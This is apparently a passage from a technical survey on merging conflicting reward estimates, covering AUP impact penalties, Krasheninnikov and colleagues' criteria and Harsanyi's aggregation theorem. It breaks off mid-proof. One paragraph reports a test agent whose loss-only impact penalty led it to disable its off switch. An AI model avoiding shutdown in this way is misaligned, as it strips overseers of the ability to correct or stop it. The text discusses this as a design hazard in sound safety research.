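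In another set of simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming ordinary soft-optimal behaviour harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. An agent that assumes the person can see both will conclude that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

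In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in the model of a person does not, in general, guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. They proved that, for any environment with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but leads to a drastically wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

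The proof relies on an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think such cases unlikely in practice, and they prove a more reassuring bound under an extra assumption. Roughly, the assumption is that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight rises doesn't become attractive again as the weight rises further. The expected error then satisfies

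$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, both under the true reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Their experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations agreed with the bound: small divergences didn't produce large errors in the reward. The assumption can fail, though, and they give a simple navigation problem where it does.

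The bound is of little use in Alice's case because her divergence from the model is large. Suppose her true preference would lead a soft-optimal person to take toast nine times in ten, but she takes cake nine times in ten. The divergence is then about 1.76. For someone who takes toast 90% of the time when the model predicts 88%, it is about 0.002, nearly 900 times smaller. The bound also concerns only a single best-fitting reward, so it doesn't address the problem with multiplying, which is that the agent isn't suitably unsure of that reward.

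### Would better models of people solve the problem?

One could reply that the likelihoods are at fault, so researchers should improve them and keep the product rule. If the language method modelled Alice's wish to impress her friends, and the choice-based method modelled her weak moments, the two might no longer conflict.

The evidence supports part of this. Ghosal and colleagues inferred better rewards by fitting one extra number to each kind of feedback, and better ones still when the agent knew the exact bias. They also tried fitting $k$ with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. This improved inference from the demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people found easy, but seven people is a very small sample. Chan and colleagues found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the agent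 knows what kind of irrationality it is. Under the assumption behind the linear bound, every improvement in the model tightens the guarantee on the reward.

Most of the strongest results come from agents that were told what the bias was, and inferring it is much harder. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues found that when the bias was extreme short-sightedness or optimism, every reward they sampled explained the behaviour about equally well or equally badly, so fitting $k$ couldn't recover the true reward. Their calibration procedure asks people to pursue a reward assigned by the experimenter. This can measure how clumsy someone is with a set of controls, but it probably wouldn't reveal a weakness for something like cake, because people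 who are only pretending to have a preference don't feel the temptation.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that more realistic assumptions help, but doubt that anyone will get a perfect model.

Relying on better models is also difficult because the models must become more accurate as the amount of data grows. Suppose one source is unbiased and, after careful modelling, the other is off by 0.5. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the product is off by 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is acceptable. If both sources then have a hundred times as much data, their standard deviations fall to 0.05. The product is still off by 0.25, but its standard deviation is now 0.035, so the true value lies seven standard deviations from the centre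 of the agent's belief. Unless the likelihoods allow for some misreading, an agent that keeps collecting evidence will eventually become certain of the wrong reward.

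## Criteria for a good merged distribution

A belief that allows for misreading can still be too broad to guide Alice's assistant. If the assistant thinks she might want anything at all, it can't choose what to make her for breakfast. To decide how broad the merged distribution should be, and in which directions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four criteria, which they call desiderata, from how the agent will use it.

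### What the agent does with its belief

An agent that learns about the reward while it acts has to earn reward now, learn more about what the person wants, and preserve its option value (the ability to pursue any still-plausible reward later). It can't finish learning before it acts. A household robot, for example, should be able to bake a cake without first learning how its owner likes the walls painted.

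Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out the exact trade-off for a simplified case. At each time step there is a probability $p$ that the person reveals the whole true reward, and the agent learns nothing before then. They proved that, while it waits, the agent should act as if the reward in state $s$ were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[r(s;\theta)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[V^*_\theta(s)\big]$$

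and should discount the future by an extra factor of $1-p$. Here $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from $s$ onwards if $\theta$ were the true reward and it knew this. The first term depends only on the average of the distribution. The second depends on the individual candidates, because each one contributes what the agent could still achieve under it. If the person never reveals the reward, $p$ is zero and only the average matters, which is why the Lavaland robots needed a separate rule for avoiding risk.

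*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion for an agent choosing between two rewards, one of uncertain value. It found that the agent often does best to delay when the two are hard to tell apart and waiting has little downside. Sometimes the agent should approach the uncertain reward just to observe it better, even if that reward currently looks somewhat worse.

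In 2021, algorithms that combined acting and learning in general settings needed a lot of computation and worked only where option value did not matter. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the problem, in which an assistant sees only the person's actions, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered acting and learning separately, asking what a distribution needs if an agent will plan with it while preserving option value, and what it needs if an agent will use it to choose questions for the person.

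### The same kitchen or a different one

The criteria also depend on where the agent will act. If someone demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen and the robot will work only there, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are equally good. The merged distribution then needs to contain a reward that produces the right behaviour, but it need not be the true reward.

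Reward functions that produce the same behavior in one kitchen can produce different behavior in another. If the first kitchen has ingredients for only cake and toast, an agent with weights of 1 for cake, 3 for toast and 0 for pasta behaves exactly like one with weights of 1, 3 and 10. If the second kitchen also has pasta, the first agent makes toast and the second makes pasta. A distribution that contains only the first reward is good enough for the first kitchen but leads to the wrong meal in the second if the person prefers pasta.

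This can happen even when the environments offer the same foods, if the same actions have different consequences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that for some common kinds of training data, if the dynamics differ in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sharpens this result by showing that for every true reward, there is another that is indistinguishable from it in training but can take any value for the actions whose consequences have changed.

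Restricting rewards to be linear in a few known features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal where the true weights lie along those directions. Demonstrations from a second environment can help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions under which two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics determine a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With a single expert, their guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. Choosing which environments to request demonstrations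 in let Villin and colleagues learn equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

These guarantees assume that all the demonstrations come from one reward and that the model of the demonstrator is at least nearly right. Alice's assistant can't rely on either assumption, since its two inputs conflict. If it is to act in a new environment, the merged distribution has to be broad enough to include her true reward.

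### A planner that preserves option value

To turn option value into a rule for choosing actions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed to stop agents doing irreversible damage while they pursue a badly specified reward. Alongside its main reward $R$, the agent has a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$. It learns how much it could earn under each of them and pays a penalty when an action changes those amounts:

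$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. An agent that breaks a vase loses value under every reward that involves the vase. The auxiliary rewards needn't resemble the true one. In simple grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated functions were enough to prevent side effects.

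Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the auxiliary set with the merged distribution, so that the agent protects its ability to pursue the rewards it considers plausible. They also counted only losses, using a truncated difference from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The impact of an action is then the expected drop in attainable value compared with doing nothing:

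$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,\varnothing) - Q_\theta(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

Their last change concerns where the penalty goes. Turner and colleagues put it inside the reward, so the agent takes it into account throughout its planning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues let the agent plan without the penalty and subtract it only when choosing the next action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\big]$$

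where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value for the task, for example under the average of the merged rewards. They wanted an agent that would start on a plan that might have a large impact, and pause for more information just before the step that destroyed option value.

Suppose the agent has flour, which it can make into dough, and the dough can become either cake or toast. The agent thinks Alice is equally likely to want each. The food she wants is worth 1 when it is ready, and the other is worth 0. Every step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

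| The agent has | Action | Value under the average reward | Impact | Total with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | Make dough | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Flour | Wait | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Dough | Make cake | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dough | Wait | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

For any $\lambda$ above about 0.11, the agent makes the dough, because both foods need it, and then stops. Subtracting the same impact inside the reward makes finishing a cake worth $0.5 - 0.45\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.11, this is positive, so the agent makes the dough and goes on to make cake or toast. When $\lambda$ is higher, finishing is never worthwhile, so the agent has no reason to make dough. With this reward, no value of $\lambda$ leads the agent to prepare the dough and then wait for instructions.

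In this example, $\lambda$ plays the same role as $p$, the chance of learning the true reward at the next step. An agent that solved the problem exactly would also wait beside the dough if $p$ were above about 0.11, and would otherwise pick a food. So $\lambda = 1$, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues use in most of their tests, would suit an agent that was certain to learn the true reward at the next step. If nobody ever reveals the true reward, the agent keeps waiting.

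In 2019, Turner and colleagues pointed out a drawback of counting only losses. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being shut down, disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve under almost every reward, and a penalty on losses alone does not count this increase. In their tests, standard AUP left the switch alone, but a version that counted only losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern using a different baseline, though they warned that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making desirable changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also counts only losses. Doing so is harmless when comparing merged distributions in a kitchen without an off switch, but it would need attention in a deployed agent.

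Doing nothing is not always a safe point of comparison, either. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that measures its impact against the crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna and colleagues also describe delayed harm. Once an agent has put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase will break even if the agent then does nothing, so comparing against doing nothing from that point gives no penalty when it breaks. The kitchen example avoids both problems because nothing changes there unless the agent acts.

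### Criterion 1: errors in single weights

All else being equal, the true reward should have a high probability in the merged distribution. Since nobody knows the true reward, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked how an input reward might plausibly be wrong. In their first model of error, each weight has some chance of being corrupted, independently of the other weights and of the other input. If such errors are rare and the inputs disagree about a weight, one of the two values is probably right. The true reward then probably belongs to the feature-by-feature set, which contains every weight vector that takes each weight from one input or the other:

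$$\Theta^{\text{indep}} = \big\{\theta \in \mathbb{R}^n : \theta_i \in \{\tilde\theta^1_i, \tilde\theta^2_i\} \text{ for every } i\big\}$$

**Criterion 1 is that the support of the merged distribution should include every reward in this set**, meaning that the distribution does not rule any of them out.

Considering only the two inputs isn't enough. Suppose that each weight in each input has a 10% chance of being corrupted and that two corrupted values never coincide. When the inputs disagree about a weight, there is a 95% chance that one of them is right. With ten disputed weights, the feature-by-feature set has a 58% chance of containing the true reward, while the chance that either input is right about all ten is only about 0.1%. A rule that treats each input as either sound or worthless would therefore almost always miss the true reward. However, the feature-by-feature set is much larger,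 with up to 1,024 members in this case.

If the agent will stay in the same environment, it is enough for the distribution to contain rewards that produce the same behaviours as the members of the set, even if it doesn't contain the members themselves.

Independent corruption is a natural model for a hand-written reward in which someone has entered a wrong number. It seems less suitable for a reward fitted to behaviour, because fitting adjusts all the weights together and an error in one may lead to compensating errors in others. The set also depends on the relative scale of the inputs. If the inputs give (cake, toast) weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3), their mixtures are (3, 3) and (1, 1), which both weight the foods equally. If the second input were ten times as large, the mixtures would be (3, 30), which strongly favours toast, and (10, 1), which strongly favours cake. The inputs therefore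 need a common scale before criterion 1 means very much.

### Criterion 2: trade-offs in between

A source can also get all the signs right and misjudge how much one feature matters compared with another. For features $i$ and $j$, the trade-off in a reward is the ratio of their weights:

$$T^{\theta}_{i,j} = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_j}$$

**Criterion 2 is that the distribution should support rewards with every trade-off between those of the two inputs.**

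Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours. Her past bookings were usually cheap, which gives (−9, −1). The assistant has four flights to choose from.

| Flight | Score with (−1, −9) | Score with (−9, −1) | Best if a dollar matters as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
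| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | more than 4 hours |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | 0.75 to 4 hours |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | 0.33 to 0.75 hours |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | less than 0.33 hours |

The first input favours the shortest flight and the second favours the cheapest. Neither favours either of the two flights in the middle, but a person who cares about both time and money might want one. If the distribution includes rewards that favour each of the four flights, the assistant has reason to check with Alice before booking. Without those rewards, it may never ask about the compromise she would have preferred. This is why criterion 2 matters most for active reward learning, in which the agent chooses its own questions.

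Criterion 1 doesn't cover this case. The feature-by-feature set contains the two inputs plus (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). The $2 flight scores highest under both of these additions, and the $6 flight doesn't score highest under any member of the set.

In a given environment, slightly different trade-offs can lead to the same behaviour. Four rewards, in which a dollar matters as much as 0.2, 0.4, 2 and 5 hours, would cover every flight in the table. If an airline added a three-hour flight for $4, that flight would be best for someone to whom a dollar matters as much as 0.6 hours, but it would not be best under any of the four rewards. The distribution needs every intermediate trade-off only if it has to work in new environments.

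Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave a better formalisation of this criterion to later work. Ratios can mislead when the inputs disagree about the sign of a weight. If both inputs give dollars a weight of −1 but one gives hours −1 and the other gives them +1, the ratios of dollars to hours are 1 and −1. The range between them includes 0, which would mean that money doesn't matter, although both inputs agree that it does.

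### Criterion 3: using what the inputs agree on

A very broad distribution can meet the first two criteria and still leave the agent unable to act. If, for every outcome, it gives weight to some rewards that favour it and others that oppose it, almost any action destroys some option value, so the planner does nothing. **Criterion 3 is that when the inputs lead to the same behaviour, the merged rewards should lead to it too.** For example, if both inputs lead a robot to use soap when washing dishes, every merged reward should as well, and the robot shouldn't have to ask.

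The criterion has three versions, stated in terms of feature expectations. The strong version considers each feature on its own. For every feature $i$,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}_i = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}^{\theta}_i = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}_i \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

The medium version applies only if the inputs agree on all the features at once:

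$$\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

The weak version applies only if every reward in the feature-by-feature set leads to the same behaviour:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\phi} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2} \text{ for all } \phi \in \Theta^{\text{indep}} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

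The strong version implies the medium version, which implies the weak one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the strong version especially useful because real sources will often agree about some aspects of behaviour but rarely about all of them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that most of the merged rewards should lead to the shared behaviour, but the formulas for all three versions require this of every reward in the support. A distribution therefore fails if it assigns any probability to Alice disliking soap, whether one in a million or one half. Yet the strong version places no restriction on soap use if one input leads to 10 uses of soap and the other to 9.99.

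The strictness also makes learning harder. If a distribution gives a reward zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, so the robot could not learn from Alice's later answers that she dislikes soap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the criterion confines the distribution to part of the space of weights, whereas active learning works better when the distribution covers the whole space. They call for a soft version that would measure how informative a distribution is.

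### Criterion 4: balance between the two behaviours

The planner protects a behaviour in proportion to how often the merged rewards favour it. **Criterion 4 is that the distribution should favour the behaviours of the two inputs about equally often:**

$$p\big(\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}\big) \approx p\big(\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a draw from the merged distribution. Both probabilities should also be substantial, since the formula alone would hold if both were zero.

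In the dough example, the agent waits when cake and toast are equally probable. It makes toast instead if the merging method puts more than 90% of the probability on toast when $\lambda = 1$, or more than 64% when $\lambda = 0.2$. An imbalance that comes only from the arithmetic of merging can therefore make the agent choose toast when the evidence doesn't show whether toast or cake is better.

Equally frequent reward functions may still not be equally protected, because impact is measured in units of reward. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want toast or cake, but toast is worth 10 to her if she wants toast, and cake is worth only 1 if she wants cake. The agent with $\lambda = 1$ then makes toast. Turner and colleagues' denominator wouldn't help, because it rescales the total penalty without putting the individual rewards on a common scale.

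### When the criteria conflict

No distribution can always meet both criterion 1 and the strong version of criterion 3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with a kitchen in which the agent can turn flour directly into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible. One input gives weights of 3 to cake, 0 to toast and 1 to pasta, and the other gives 0, 3 and 1. The feature-by-feature set has four members:

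| Cake | Toast | Pasta | What the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Toast |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Cake or toast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Pasta |

Neither input leads to pasta, so the strong version of criterion 3 excludes any reward that does. But criterion 1 requires the last reward in the table, which leads only to pasta. This conflict affects what the agent should do, because it should keep the flour if pasta is possible and make dough otherwise.

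If the weights are corrupted independently and all errors are equally likely, the candidate in which Alice wants pasta is as probable as each of the other three. The inputs disagree about two weights, so each candidate requires exactly two corrupted entries. If the first input is entirely right, for instance, the second must be wrong about both cake and toast. If Alice wants pasta, each input has wrongly given a high weight to one food. An agent that made dough would therefore have a one-in-four chance of ruining the only meal Alice wanted. Criterion 1 seems the better guide when people wrote the weights down separately and nobody checked what the agent would do with them.

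The strong version of criterion 3 makes more sense when each source is good evidence about behaviour, which is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume about designers in inverse reward design. Two designers watched the agent in this kitchen make cake or toast and never pasta, and each was satisfied. The weight of 1 on pasta had no effect on what they saw, so it is weak evidence that Alice might want pasta most. This argument holds only for the kitchen they watched. If the next kitchen has no eggs or bread, the weight on pasta may decide what the agent makes.

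The reason the sources agree also matters. Alice's words and her choices may both rule out pasta because she dislikes it, or because the conversation was about cake and toast and the café sold nothing else. The feature expectations are the same either way, so the strong version of criterion 3 treats the two cases alike, even though in the second neither source gives evidence about whether she likes pasta.

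### Unequal sources and shared mistakes

Under criterion 4, the inputs count as equally credible. If Alice's words had proved right four times in five about what she was later glad to have eaten, and her habits only half the time, a balanced distribution would ignore that difference. Several merging methods have settings that give one source more weight than the other. The criteria include no guidance on when to use these settings, and the resulting imbalance would be a fault under criterion 4.

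Shared mistakes are more serious. If both inputs give sugar the same wrong weight, so does every member of the feature-by-feature set, and criterion 1 offers no protection. The strong version of criterion 3 makes this worse because it requires every merged reward to reproduce any behaviour the inputs agree on, including behaviour Alice would hate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable trade-off, because the more an agent trusts its inputs about desirable behaviour, the less protection it has when they are wrong. Shared mistakes are likely when two methods learn from the same data or make the same assumption about people.

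The original form of AUP suggests a partial remedy. Its random auxiliary rewards contained no information about what anyone wanted, yet they kept agents from doing damage that would have mattered under many different rewards. An agent could reserve a small share of its merged distribution for such rewards, to give it some reason to avoid irreversible steps even where its inputs agree. This mixture would violate criterion 3 as written, though a soft version of the criterion could allow it. Someone would still have to choose the size of the share, and too large a share would again make the agent too cautious to make breakfast.

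## Merging in reward space

The least computationally demanding way to build a merged distribution is to do arithmetic on the weights, which requires no planning and no model of the environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe five of these reward-space methods, mainly as baselines for their own. All five assume that the true weights lie somewhere between those of the two inputs, but they define "between" differently.

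### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest method returns one reward:

$$\theta = \tilde\theta^1 + \alpha\,\tilde\theta^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the second input counts. The agent then treats $\theta$ as the true reward and has no uncertainty left. Earlier work commonly combined rewards this way.

The main argument for adding comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a group's judgements must take the form of a weighted sum if they meet two conditions. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates them for reinforcement learning:

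1. Each individual's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the group's. These are consistency conditions which guarantee that some value function $V$ ranks prospects by its expected value.
2. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. This is called Pareto indifference.

The group's value function is then

$$V_\Sigma = c + \sum_i w_i V_i$$

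with the same weights $w_i$ in every situation.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* using little more than coin flips. Ann and Bob each have a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst fruit to 1 for their best. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Bob's for a strawberry is $s$. In the first of two gambles, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives each of them their worst fruit. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob his worst fruit, and tails gives Ann her worst fruit and Bob the strawberry.

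Each person has a 50% chance of the better fruit in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the group must be too. Let the group's scale assign 0 to both people getting their worst fruit. The gambles are then equally good only if the value of serving both people equals the value of serving Ann alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. When Bob is certain to get his worst fruit, the group ranks prospects as Ann does, so serving her alone is worth $a$ times some constant $w$. Likewise, serving Bob alone is worth $s$ times a constant $v$. Serving both is therefore worth $aw + sv$, a weighted sum.

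Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a slightly stronger second condition, under which a prospect is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes the weights positive. Pitis prefers plain indifference because it allows a negative weight for someone like a sociopath, whose preferences the group might want to oppose.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a matching result for policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one party's expected return without lowering another's. With two parties, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected returns to them. If the agent may choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex polygon, and each point on its upper-right edge maximises some weighted sum of the two returns. An agent that maximises a positively weighted sum of two input rewards never chooses a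 policy when another is better under both.

### What the theorem assumes

Merging rewards with a fixed weighted sum requires the parties to agree about probabilities. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities after seeing the cake would follow this policy. The problem mostly disappears when one agent merges two input rewards, because it can evaluate both with its own model of the world.

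Differences in patience are more relevant. Pitis describes someone who values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but takes only 10% off the value of work. When the two are summed, playing today and working every day after is worth 3.20, while starting work today is worth 3.00. Tomorrow the same calculation favours another day of play, so the person never works, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that if discount rates can differ, no sum of the usual kind satisfies all the axioms and also keeps today's plans consistent with tomorrow's choices. The merged reward has to depend on what the agent did earlier. Alice's taste for cake and her concern for her health may well have different discount rates.

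*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions are weakened by a margin, the group's utility function still lies within half that margin of a weighted sum, so small violations do little harm. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite more fundamental objections. Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects, and some economists reject one of the expected-utility axioms.

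The main obstacle for Alice's assistant, however, is that it has two estimates of one person's interests, at least one of them wrong, whereas Ann and Bob are two people whose interests both count. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore treat Harsanyi's result as supporting addition only when the utility functions are correctly specified. Alice may care whether a cake contains nuts even if both of the assistant's sources are indifferent to it.

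There is a better argument for adding in her case. If the assistant thinks the first input is right with probability $p$ and the second is right otherwise, the expected weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^*] = p\,\tilde\theta^1 + (1-p)\,\tilde\theta^2$$

Critch and Russell likewise observe that maximising a weighted sum is the same as acting optimally when a weighted coin decides whose problem the agent is in. The sum is therefore the right objective for an assistant that will never learn more, but it poorly represents the uncertainty of one that can ask Alice what she wants. It replaces "she wants toast or she wants cake" with "she wants both, half as much", so a planner given only the sum places no value on keeping its options open until it learns which she wants.

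*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem by letting each individual have a set of utility functions instead of one. For every way of picking one function from each individual's set, the group's set must contain essentially a weighted sum of the functions picked. The group therefore ends up with many weighted sums, which keeps more of the uncertainty and is closer to what the remaining methods produce.

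### The scale problem

Like an average of reward models, a weighted sum depends on the scale of its inputs. In the flight example, the inputs are weights of (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) on dollars and hours. Their sum is (−10, −10), so a dollar matters as much as an hour and the assistant books the $2 flight. Multiplying the second input by 100, to (−900, −100), would not change how it ranks flights, but the sum would become (−901, −109). A dollar would then matter as much as 8.3 hours, and the assistant would book the nine-hour flight for $1.

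Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) explains that the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so Alice's and Bob's utility functions don't determine whether her preference for coffee over tea is stronger than his for beer over vodka. The article studies ways to put such functions on a common scale. Range normalisation gives every function the same gap between its best and worst options, while variance normalisation gives every function the same variance in the options' scores. The article favours variance normalisation as the most plausible way to give each function equal influence.

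Either method would undo the factor of 100, but the result depends on which options are included. With the four original flights, both inputs have a range of 64, so range normalisation doesn't change their balance. If the airline adds a nine-hour flight for $100, which nobody would take, the ranges become 163 and 891, and dividing each input by its range shrinks the second much more. A dollar now matters as much as 0.29 hours in the sum, and the assistant switches from the $2 flight to the $9 one.

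*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any method which normalises separately for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. It therefore recommends normalising over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by their probability. This is sensible, but it requires a model of the environments the agent may face, so the reward functions can no longer be merged using their weights alone.

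Scale does mean something when a reward comes from fitting a soft-optimal model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the softmax function, which turns values into choice probabilities, gives the same probabilities for two sets of values only if they differ by a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends this to decisions over many steps. Once the rationality parameter is fixed, the reward may still be ambiguous in other ways, but not in its overall scale. If Alice took cake 99 times in 100 instead of 90, the gap between her fitted weights would rise from 2.2 to 4.6 (with $k = 1$).

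A sum of two fitted rewards thus gives more influence to the more consistent behaviour. This is reasonable if people are more consistent about what matters more to them, though a habit can be very consistent without mattering much. The scale of a hand-written reward doesn't reflect consistency, so someone still has to choose $\alpha$ when adding one to a fitted reward.

### A Gaussian around the average

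The second method extends the Gaussian product for Alice's single weight to a whole vector of weights, treating each input as the true weights plus noise. With a flat prior and a noise variance of 1 for both inputs, the merged distribution is

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta;\ \frac{\tilde\theta^1+\tilde\theta^2}{2},\ \frac{1}{2}I\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the errors in different weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

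Since a bell curve never reaches zero, this distribution rules nothing out and formally satisfies criteria 1 and 2. As with Alice's single weight, it can still make the inputs almost impossible. In the flight example, the centre is (−5, −5), and the density at either input is about $10^{-14}$ of the density at the centre. The $2 flight ranks highest under about 92% of rewards drawn from the distribution, and the $6 flight under about 8%. The two flights that rank highest under the inputs together do so in fewer than one draw in 100,000.

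The same distribution can be too broad where the inputs agree. If both give soap a weight of 1, the merged weight is negative in about 8% of draws. With ten such features, a draw has about a 56% chance of getting at least one sign wrong. The Gaussian method therefore fails even the weak version of criterion 3. Scale matters here too, because the noise has a fixed size. The merged weight would be negative 44% of the time if both inputs gave soap a weight of 0.1, and almost never if both gave it 10.

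### Every combination of the two inputs

The third method spreads its belief along the straight line between the inputs:

$$\theta_b = b\,\tilde\theta^1 + (1-b)\,\tilde\theta^2, \qquad b \sim \text{Beta}(\beta_1, \beta_2)$$

The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set both its parameters to 0.5, which makes values near 0 and 1 more common than values in the middle, so many draws are close to one input or the other. Rewards of the form $\theta_b$ are convex combinations of the inputs.

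Convex combinations preserve any behaviour on which the inputs fully agree, so this method meets the medium version of criterion 3. The proof is short. Suppose optimising either input leads to the same feature expectations $\mathcal{F}$. Since $\mathcal{F}$ is optimal for both, every other attainable $\mathcal{F}'$ satisfies

$$\tilde\theta^{1\top}\mathcal{F} \ge \tilde\theta^{1\top}\mathcal{F}' \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde\theta^{2\top}\mathcal{F} \ge \tilde\theta^{2\top}\mathcal{F}'$$

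Multiply the first inequality by $b$ and the second by $1-b$. Neither number is negative, so both inequalities keep their direction, and adding them gives

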